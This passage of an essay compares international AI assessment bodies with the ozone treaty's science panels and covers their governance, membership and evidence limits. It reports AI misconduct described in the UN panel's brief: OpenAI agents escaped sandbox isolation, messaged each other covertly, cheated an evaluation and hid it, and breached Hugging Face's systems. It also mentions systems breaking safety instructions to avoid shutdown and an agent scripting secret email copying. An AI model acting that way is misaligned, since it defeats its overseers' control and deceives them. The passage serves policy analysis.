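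Some critics think the report's scope is too narrow. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the Dutch researcher Roel Dobbe's response to the first full report, objects that the report deals mainly with technical fixes. Dobbe comes from system safety, which treats accidents as failures of whole organisations and not only of machines. He points out that, according to that report itself, technical risk assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

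The second edition partly addresses his concerns, with sections on institutional challenges and on how society can withstand harm, and it lists him as an informal reviewer. But it also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to focus on risks from the most advanced systems, leaving the rest to bodies such as the UN AI Panel. Bengio and his colleagues made this change after consultation, whereas at the IPCC, member governments would have had to negotiate the new outline, as they did in Hangzhou.

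### What governments have done with it

The UK government says the panel members' official task includes sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries. There is plenty of evidence that the findings are used this way. For instance, the Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the second edition and names the Australians who contributed.

Evidence that a government made a decision because of the report is much harder to find. Before the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, promised in a UK government press release that Bengio's work would play "a substantial role" in the discussions. In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report similarly announced that the findings would inform the summit in India. Both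 statements came from people involved in producing the report and were made before the summits took place.

The Paris summit in February 2025 suggests that the report has little influence on summits. Bengio's team presented the first full report there, with the support of 30 countries, but Britain and the United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain complained that the declaration did not deal adequately with national security. The report and the declaration were separate efforts, and Britain had commissioned the report, so its refusal to sign cannot have come from doubt about the science.

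Governments that like the report can also draw different lessons from it. In the forewords to the second edition, Britain's AI minister writes about trust and the adoption of AI, while India's technology minister links safety to fair access to data and computing power. Bengio did not expect the India summit to produce a treaty. He told the news site Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that coordination between countries "can be informal" and that summits help it along.

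No law or binding international decision appears to be based directly on the report. The closest case is probably in California, where a group of experts advising the governor drew on the first full report for its 2025 account of the risks. California's law on frontier AI, passed later that year, cites the group's principles in its findings. Two of the group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later helped write the second edition of the international report, so the connection may be due as much to shared personnel as to the document.

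Three years is a short time to judge the AI report's influence, and the influence of the early ozone assessments is also hard to prove. But those assessments fed into an existing negotiation over limits on named chemicals, and there has been no comparable negotiation for the AI report to inform.

### The United States and the second edition

The United States supported the first full report. The UK government's list of panel members includes Saif Khan, an adviser at the US Department of Commerce. The panel had 30 countries in both Key Updates, but the second edition lists 29, with only the United States missing.

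Bengio has confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The US government has not explained why. It might have disliked the content, but in January 2026 it was also leaving other international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC, so its refusal may have been part of a wider withdrawal.

The American objection had little practical effect on the text. The report came out on 3 February, in time for the summit in India. Many of its writers were from American universities, and the main American AI companies commented on it. If the United States had objected to an IPCC summary in the same way, it could have held up approval for as long as the other governments insisted on consensus. The political loss is greater, because most of the leading AI developers are American and the government with the most power over them has not accepted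 the findings as a shared starting point.

### Is it better to have no client?

Article 6 obliges the Parties to consider the ozone panels' findings. Governments have no such obligation to consider the International AI Safety Report, so they can ignore it without arguing against it or even putting it on an agenda.

The report's defenders can reply that having no formal client keeps it independent. No government can demand changes in return for accepting the text, and none can delay publication by disputing the timetable, as IPCC members have done for nearly three years. The American withdrawal is good evidence for this. If the report had needed formal acceptance from every country on its panel, Bengio would have had to choose between weakening it and missing the summit.

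The ozone panels show that a scientific body can have a formal client and still control its own text, as the SAP does. The International AI Safety Report's independence is protected by the rule giving its writers and chair the last word. They could keep that rule if governments also agreed to discuss the report at a fixed meeting and respond to it. However, governments with a duty to respond might take more interest in the wording and press for a say over it. Ozone negotiators mostly refrained from doing so, but the industries involved were smaller and the Parties already had a treaty they wanted to make work.

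The report has no client, but it still depends on governments, especially Britain's. Britain commissioned the report, hosts most of its secretariat and holds the copyright. It agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a suitable long-term home, and in February 2026 the secretariat was still shared between Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila. If Britain lost interest and withdrew its staff and money, it could damage the report more than the United States did by withdrawing its name. The schedule also depends on a series of summits that no government is obliged to continue, and each host sets its own agenda.

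## The UN scientific panel on AI

The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI also created an annual meeting of governments to discuss the panel's findings, whereas no body of governments has a duty to read the International AI Safety Report. But the meeting has no treaty to apply or limits to tighten, so the UN panel is still in a weaker position than the ozone panels.

### What Resolution 79/325 set up

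According to Leila Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre, the idea for the panel came from a UN advisory body that spent nearly a year studying international discussions of AI and concluded that they needed a common factual basis. Governments took up the idea in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. On 26 August 2025, after months of negotiation, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

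The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its main task is to issue assessments "synthesizing" existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to the resolution quoted in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. It publishes an annual report, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and thematic briefs on new issues between reports. Military uses of AI are outside its remit.

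The annual report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other interested groups discuss international cooperation. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Unlike the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, these governments have no common controls to review, so a government that dislikes a finding does not have to act on it.

### Who may change the text

Negotiators considered more complicated designs. The first draft of the resolution, from March 2025, had one committee of 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly and another of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Members of both committees would have served as individuals.

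A month later, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed replacing the advisers with a council of 40 member states. Fifteen to twenty experts with no current ties to government or industry would draft the annual report. Four working groups would supply them with material on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each group could include up to three people with industry ties.

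The experts' text would stand unless the council amended it, and each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent. The council would also approve the finished report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues expected governments to publicise and use a report more if they had approved it. They also pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a board of 35 states approves safety standards.

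If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes. A single government could not delete a sentence, although it can at the IPCC. But 14 governments could block approval of the whole report, and could use that threat to bargain over sentences they lacked the votes to amend. The Montreal Protocol also has a two-thirds rule, but the Parties use it to decide how far to cut a chemical after the scientists have finished writing. A council voting on the report itself would be deciding what the evidence shows, which a majority is poorly placed to do.

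| | First draft, March 2025 | Morse and colleagues, April 2025 | Adopted, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers or governments | 40 advisers, serving as individuals | Council of 40 member states | None |
| Experts | 20 | 15 to 20, plus four working groups | 40 |
| Control of the text | Expert committee oversees all reports | Experts draft; council can amend by two-thirds | The panel alone |

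Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In his June 2026 analysis, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance.

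His main argument is that scientific advice to governments needs both credibility and political legitimacy. Heavy government involvement damages credibility, while experts cut off from governments may produce findings that nobody uses. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, address this by having all their member states meet to set rules on conflicts of interest, review and approval. Governments could not agree on such rules for AI and adopted a vague resolution instead, so the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the procedures themselves.

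Oweke's comparison leaves out the ozone panels, which suggest a less drastic choice than the one the negotiators debated. The Parties endorse the Scientific Assessment Panel's co-chairs and choose many of its topics, but leave the wording to the scientists. A similar arrangement might have given developing countries some of the guidance they wanted without letting any government edit the findings.

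He also doubts that the panel can stay as independent as governments intended. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Some of the ozone treaty's technical committees have a larger industry presence, but those committees have had detailed rules on disclosure and recusal since 2012, and the AI panel started with none.

The secretariat is a further difficulty. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it and hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. It also states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the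 UN does not review or approve the findings.

### The vote on the members

The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The UN record of the meeting shows that the United States and Paraguay voted against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 of the UN's 193 member states did not take part in the vote. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

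The United States opposed the appointments but could not stop them, because the Assembly decides by majority. If the appointments had required consensus, as the IPCC's budget and timetable do, the panel might still have no members. But the vote is a bad sign for the panel's influence, because the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to recent estimates cited in the panel's preliminary report. Two of the members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are listed under the United States, but they can't commit its government to anything.

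The members come from 37 countries, and no country has more than two. Eight are from Africa. The International AI Safety Report also has a geographically diverse panel, but here the diverse group writes the report instead of commenting on drafts. (Nationality can mislead a little: Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton.)

Some members are not technical specialists. Yoshua Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and other members include a philosopher of technology and a researcher on children's use of digital media. The panel's 40 members are covering the science, the harms and the economics as one group, while the ozone treaty divides these subjects among three panels.

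### A first report in under five months

The panel members' terms began on 12 February 2026. The members first met on 3 March and met in person in Madrid in April. The General Assembly held an informal briefing on the panel's work on 19 June, and the preliminary report came out on 1 July, 20 weeks after the terms began and five days before the Global Dialogue. The 1989 ozone assessment, which was fast by the Montreal Protocol's standards, took most of a year.

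The panel saved time partly by attempting less. UN staff had described the July document in advance as the first annual report, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released it as "preliminary" and promised a comprehensive one in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
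- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The chapter on all seven is about 18 pages long, with less than two pages on the economy. The 2022 ozone assessment is 509 pages long and covers a much narrower subject.

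The central finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than governments' ability to measure or control them. The panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision, will obey their instructions, and it finds growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

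Much of this was already in the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel says more about who benefits from AI and who makes decisions about it. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption is far lower in poorer countries, and companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess these models themselves. These findings may be the most relevant part of the panel's report for a government without a national AI institute.

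The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The ozone negotiators had a version of this problem in 1987, but two years later their science panel could compare the effects of different cuts. The AI panel's executive summary calls for investment in governments' capacity to evaluate AI but includes no comparable estimate of what different policies would achieve.

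Members had full discretion over the content and support it as a "broad consensus", which means that no member has to endorse every point. This was a practical way to finish quickly with 40 authors, but recording objections would have shown readers which findings some members doubted.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, disputes the claim that the panel's mandate is strictly scientific. He argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk involves political assumptions, as does advising countries on how to attract investment in AI. He also sees a tension between the report's warnings about a few dominant companies and its encouragement of wider adoption, since poorer countries would depend on those companies for infrastructure. This tension does not invalidate the evidence of concentration, but the panel's broad scope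 does leave its values open to challenge. The ozone panels rarely have to defend theirs, because governments had already agreed in a treaty to protect the ozone layer.

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September 2026, deals with a single event. OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to the panel's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* page, between May and July the agents got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate, cheated the evaluation and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps.

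According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool that OpenAI had not designed for communication between agents.

The panel's interpretation depends on the difference between a mistake and misalignment. A misaligned system consistently acts toward a goal that conflicts with what its users want. Making a system more capable usually reduces mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge, but it can make misalignment worse. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages in which the panel treats the breach as a documented case of misalignment, since the agents pursued a goal that nobody had assigned them.

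The panel also found that several safeguards failed at once: network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and response. Taking the two findings together, Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now occurred outside a laboratory.

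The panel's conclusions are more cautious than some of the publicity. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It does not predict a severe case or estimate how likely one is, and says only that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk, for example through incident reporting, but makes no recommendations and leaves the choice to governments. It gives a good reason for sharing incident reports across borders: no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

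### Whose evidence it was

The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR, and earlier studies of misalignment, and it gathered no evidence of its own.

Some of these sources are more independent of OpenAI than others. Hugging Face had its own reasons to find out what had happened to its systems, so its account of the intrusion is somewhat like the measurements from the Korean and Japanese stations that detected CFC-11 from China. But Hugging Face could see only what reached its own servers, and the evidence on how the agents coordinated and what they wrote to one another came from inside OpenAI.

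METR's contribution was also limited. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, OpenAI engaged METR for a brief review of specific questions, and METR said explicitly that this was not a comprehensive search for root causes. The panel therefore had an outside check on the agents' behaviour but much less of one on the management decisions that made the breach possible.

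OpenAI's interpretation of the breach changed over the summer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The panel reached a similar view. They may agree because both are right, but a sceptic can fairly point out that the company under scrutiny supplied much of the evidence.

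### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel misread the case. (Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.) In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. The company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They argue that existing liability law could deal with that without invoking disputed scenarios of human extinction. The panel discusses liability but stresses the difficulties, such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care.

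Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere it writes that agents "willingly" risked losing their reward to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues regard the agents' written reasoning as plausible text that doesn't reveal intentions.

Part of this criticism is unfair. The panel's press release gives overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson, and most of the failed safeguards in the brief were OpenAI's responsibility. The finding that agents broke rules and hid it is also based on what they did, regardless of what their messages meant. The criticism is stronger on motives, where the panel went further than the evidence required.

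The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Better engineering and the threat of lawsuits might be enough if weak isolation was the main cause, but stronger isolation would only contain the problem if training produces agents that work against their instructions. One incident can't show which explanation is right, because it involved both a conflicting goal and a poorly isolated environment. Evidence of similar behaviour in well-secured systems would help the panel's case.

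Some evidence may be emerging. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The company suspected that a side effect of training was the cause but was not sure. This evidence is weak because it is another case that outsiders know about only from OpenAI.

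### How close the brief comes to an ozone panel's reply

The panel's brief appeared ten weeks after the end of the breach of Hugging Face's production systems, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI and METR had published their main findings on 26 August, so the panel had less than four weeks to work with them. The ozone treaty's technology panel took longer on CFC-11, delivering its final reply 16 months after the first paper.

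Publishing quickly meant somewhat less scrutiny. Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific review than annual reports, and the panel published this one as an "advance unedited version" that it would update. The ozone panels also issue preliminary findings, but they do so for governments that have asked for them and will discuss them before the final reply.

The two kinds of document are similar in form. Both are short reports on one problem, produced between larger assessments, and the experts who write them decide the final text. The biggest difference is that no government asked for the AI brief. The ozone scientists can also raise a subject without being asked, but when the Parties ask a question, they set a deadline and discuss the answer at a meeting. The Global Dialogue was not due to meet again until about eight months after the brief came out. A request from governments would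 also have protected the panel from one of Tucker and colleagues' complaints, that it chose this incident to suit a particular view of AI.

The panel had no formal recipient for its brief, so it relied on timing, releasing the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Guterres backed it the same day. In a declaration also adopted that day, 22 countries said AI must remain under human control and called for exploring a new international institution. They must have drafted the declaration before they could read the published brief, so it is not evidence that the brief influenced them.

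The other large difference is evidence. The AI panel had nothing like the air samples that revealed the extra CFC-11 and, unlike American investigators, it had no power to demand documents. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. It warns that talk of "rogue" agents could hamper these inquiries by drawing attention away from management's decisions. If investigators publish their findings, the panel would have much better evidence about OpenAI's part in the breach and could use it to revise the brief.

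### The 2027 report

As of July 2026, the panel planned to publish its next annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That gives it about ten months, twice as long as it had for the preliminary report. But this comprehensive report will need more thorough review, and the panel has also promised further briefs in the meantime. If it keeps to a yearly cycle, the present members will also write the 2028 report before their terms end in February 2029.

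## Where the ozone model fits AI and where it fails

Proposals to use the ozone panels as a model for AI contain very little about the panels themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI that would build expert agreement on the technology's risks and opportunities. It names the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES, and the ozone Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) as bodies the commission could imitate, but gives the SAP only one sentence and a footnote. The paper calls for a clear buffer between experts and policymakers, which the SAP has, but the only drafting procedure it describes is the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

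The paper's 11 co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, who now chairs one international AI assessment and co-chairs the other, and people who worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They doubted that a politically representative commission could reach a scientific consensus, and thought AI's pace might call for faster-moving panels with less formal authority. The SAP only partly fits that description, because its authority comes from a treaty.

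Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for an ozone-type AI panel since. People who bring up the Montreal Protocol usually mean its controls. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent for a global moratorium on unauthorised advanced AI. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* applies the treaty's history to a neighbouring field. Morse and colleagues, who designed a UN panel for AI, listed nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change as precedents. The case for the ozone model therefore has to come from the institutions' own records.

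### Four assessment bodies compared

| | SAP | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Parties to the Montreal Protocol, who must consider its findings | 195 member governments; the UN climate talks also use its reports | None with a duty to respond | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which discusses its annual report |
| Scope | Ozone layer, controlled gases and some related climate questions | Climate science, impacts and ways to cut emissions | Risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI, and safeguards | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military uses |
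| People | Four co-chairs; hundreds of authors and reviewers | 782 authors in the Sixth Assessment | 33 writers and a chair; over 100 experts in all | 40 members |
| Cycle | Four years, with replies to questions in between | Five to eight years | About a year, with occasional updates | One year, with briefs in between |
| Who approves the text | The scientists | Governments, line by line, for the summaries | The writers and chair | The panel |
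| Power to trigger rules | None of its own, but the Parties can adjust binding limits in response | None; its reports inform negotiations | None | None |

All four bodies avoid prescribing policy. The SAP is unusual because its scientists control the text and governments can turn its findings into binding limits. The two AI bodies have similar editorial independence, more or less by accident, but neither reports to a body that can set such limits.

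Six features of the ozone problem helped the panels succeed, and AI shares some of them more than others.

### A client that can act

The Parties to the Montreal Protocol have to review their controls at least every four years, and they can tighten them without new ratification. No group of governments has similar powers over AI worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a possible treaty but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. Even an excellent AI panel could only offer information, because there would be no international limits to adjust in response to its findings.

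Useful assessments can come before a treaty. Scientists wrote the 1985 ozone assessment before any treaty limited CFCs. But governments were already discussing international controls, and nothing comparable is under way for AI.

Another reply draws on radiation safety. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which has reported to the General Assembly since 1955. The committee sets no standards, but the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its evaluations to set them. An AI panel could likewise influence binding rules through a regulator it did not report to. But the radiation committee depends on other bodies to act on its findings, and an AI panel would first need such a regulator to exist.

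Velasco and colleagues think that separating assessment from regulation makes experts more credible. Velasco leads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the AI panel's secretariat, so she has some stake in the matter. However, Pouget and colleagues warn in a Carnegie Endowment paper that a purely scientist-led UN process could water down its content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The UN then created a panel much like that. Letting governments choose some of the questions, as the Parties do, would involve them without giving them control of the answers.

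For now, no worldwide client for AI can act. Some regional or smaller ones might be able to.

### A common measure of harm

Ozone depletion potential (ODP) lets governments add up the damage from different gases on one scale. AI's harms are much harder to add up because there is no common unit for a stolen database, lost jobs and help with a biological weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides these harms into misuse by people, misalignment of the systems themselves, and systemic effects such as mass unemployment. It cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which did not fit a single category.

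Most treaty proposals use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. Regulators can count it, as they can count tonnes of CFCs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would begin regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

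Compute is more like raw tonnage than ODP, because it measures how much went into a model and only roughly indicates what the model can do. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, but part comes from more efficient methods, which allow increasingly capable models to stay below a fixed compute threshold.

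Direct estimates of harm are no better established. Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but AI risk models cannot be checked this way because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Many existing estimates are probably lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur.

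Yet ODP is itself only a relative measure, and the Parties did not need to know how many skin cancers a tonne of halon would cause. A workshop that Jackson and colleagues held reached a similar idea: two risk models can disagree widely about total damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. For a single type of harm, a relative scale for AI might look like this:

relative uplift of model x = (success rate with x − success rate without AI) ÷ (success rate with a reference model − success rate without AI)

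Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks without AI, 20% with the reference model and 40% with a new one. The new model's relative uplift is (40 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 3. Developers and outside evaluators already run such studies, in which novices attempt a challenge with unrestricted access to a model. The formula and numbers are illustrative, and nobody has adopted such a scale.

Such a scale would have two weaknesses that ODP does not. First, the same uplift could cause more or less harm next year as defenders patch software and attackers change tactics, whereas ozone chemistry does not adapt in this way. Second, a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge is not necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe in that respect, according to an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that Scholefield and colleagues cite. A usable measure might therefore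 emerge for cyberattacks, where evaluators can test the outcome fairly directly, well before one for loss of control.

### Measuring without the producers' help

A station in South Korea could detect CFC-11 from Chinese factories without anyone's permission, and scientists could calculate global emissions from measurements of the air. But people who test unreleased AI models need the developer's consent and sometimes, as happened in 2026, the US government's.

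The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many leading models before release. Companies let it do so voluntarily, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time with Claude Mythos 5.1, released in early September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

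Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An American official said that the developers were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration wanted to secure its own systems first, which is reasonable when models can find weaknesses in software. But under this policy, even the world's best-funded government testing body had to wait for another government to test the models first.

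The Trump administration lifted the block on 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The institute, which can lose its access within a month, also hosts most of the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, one of the two international assessments.

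This is probably where AI differs most from ozone, although outsiders can still gather some evidence. Once a company releases a model, researchers can test the public version, and victims of an attack can examine their own servers, as Hugging Face did. Large training runs also need data centres full of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, so governments may be able to track computing power without relying on developers' word. Tracking computing power is the closest equivalent to sampling the air, but it would show only that someone had trained a large model, not how the model behaved.

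Testing after release also misses earlier harm, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that were still in training and evaluation. To study such cases, a panel would need a legal right to inspect developers' systems, or companies would need some other reason to share evidence. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which began because companies hesitated to give safety data directly to regulators. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk in good faith. These arrangements would produce more evidence, but companies would still decide much of what to report.

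### Substitutes at a bearable cost

CFC producers could sell other refrigerants, but developers of advanced AI have no obvious replacement to sell, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers want. In October 2026, for example, Narayan said that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in official systems. A ban on models that can find such weaknesses would also take this tool away from defenders.

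The CFC phase-out has a serious weakness as a precedent for an AI moratorium, because companies would have no equivalent of HFCs to sell in the meantime. Hausenloy and colleagues write that the world moved to safer HFC technology, and they expect most AI development to continue under their plan. But a moratorium would leave the most advanced work to a single international body.

The analogy works better for particular practices than for AI as a whole. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking developers to keep frontier models isolated from outside networks at first. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) reports their view that stronger isolation and procedures could have prevented some of the recent breaches. A developer can substitute a better-sealed environment and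 run the same test there, which takes more money and time but doesn't require the company to give up its product.

Governments would need engineers to tell them how much safeguards cost. The ozone treaty's technology panel (TEAP) answered such questions for refrigerators and circuit boards, with help from people whose employers had a stake in the answer. For AI, such a panel could compare ways of isolating agents, storing passwords or monitoring tests. It would be much less useful if governments asked how to replace a general-purpose model.

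### The speed of the technology

The SAP takes about two years to write an assessment. CFC-11's concentration changes by only 1 or 2% in that time. AI systems can change a great deal, and the length of task they can complete gives a rough idea of how much:

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Systems limited to one-hour tasks when drafting began would have successors that could complete 64-hour tasks by publication two years later, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. The 2026 ozone assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted at least seven months before its planned publication. In seven months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 3.4-fold.

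Estimates of the doubling time vary. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months at an 80% success rate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). METR gave 89 days since 2024 at a 50% success rate in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The UN AI Panel cites four to seven months. The table shows growth under three of these doubling times.

| Interval | Length | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
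|---|---|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's and METR's findings to the UN panel's brief on Hugging Face | 26 days | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| From the ozone assessment's cut-off to publication | 7 months | 5.3-fold | 3.4-fold | 2-fold |
| From the Parties' decision on CFC-11 to TEAP's final reply | 10 months | 11-fold | 5.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Writing the second International AI Safety Report | 12 months | 17-fold | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
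| Writing an ozone assessment | 24 months | about 300-fold | 64-fold | 11-fold |

These multiples are less certain than they look. If the doubling time were 4.2 months instead of four, growth over two years would be 52-fold instead of 64-fold. By spring 2026 the best models had already reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure, so nobody can confirm that the trend has continued. The tasks mostly involve software, and test conditions are tidier than those of ordinary work. Danger also does not necessarily grow in proportion to task length.

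Even with the slowest estimate in the table, the ozone timetable is too slow to describe what the newest systems can do. The treaty's quicker procedures would also have difficulty keeping up. TEAP's reply on CFC-11 was fast for a treaty body, but it took as long as two and a half doublings at the four-month rate. Governments need about another year to propose and adopt an adjustment and bring it into force. Scholefield and colleagues survey suggestions for faster rules. One draft treaty would have governments review their compute threshold at least once a year, while other researchers think the threshold may need revising every couple of months.

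Supporters of regular assessments have moved towards shorter cycles. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, notes that the demand for timely results makes the UN panel's mandate quite different from that of most scientific panels. Velasco and colleagues suggest short, targeted evaluations alongside comprehensive reviews. The short evaluations would still be checked less, since a panel with ten weeks cannot put its chapters through four rounds of review.

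However, some subjects change more slowly than the best AI models, such as the reasons isolation fails, the number of qualified inspectors in a country and developers' legal duties. A panel could study these over a year without its findings becoming useless.

An AI panel could also state its findings as conditions. The 1989 ozone panel compared projected chlorine with the level at which the Antarctic hole had appeared, so its comparison stayed useful when emission forecasts changed. An AI panel might conclude that a certain type of isolation is adequate only for agents below a given level of cyber skill, and governments could then apply that finding to each new model. Such a level would be harder to set for AI, because researchers have few observations comparable to the chlorine level at which the hole appeared.

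### Agreeing on what counts as harm

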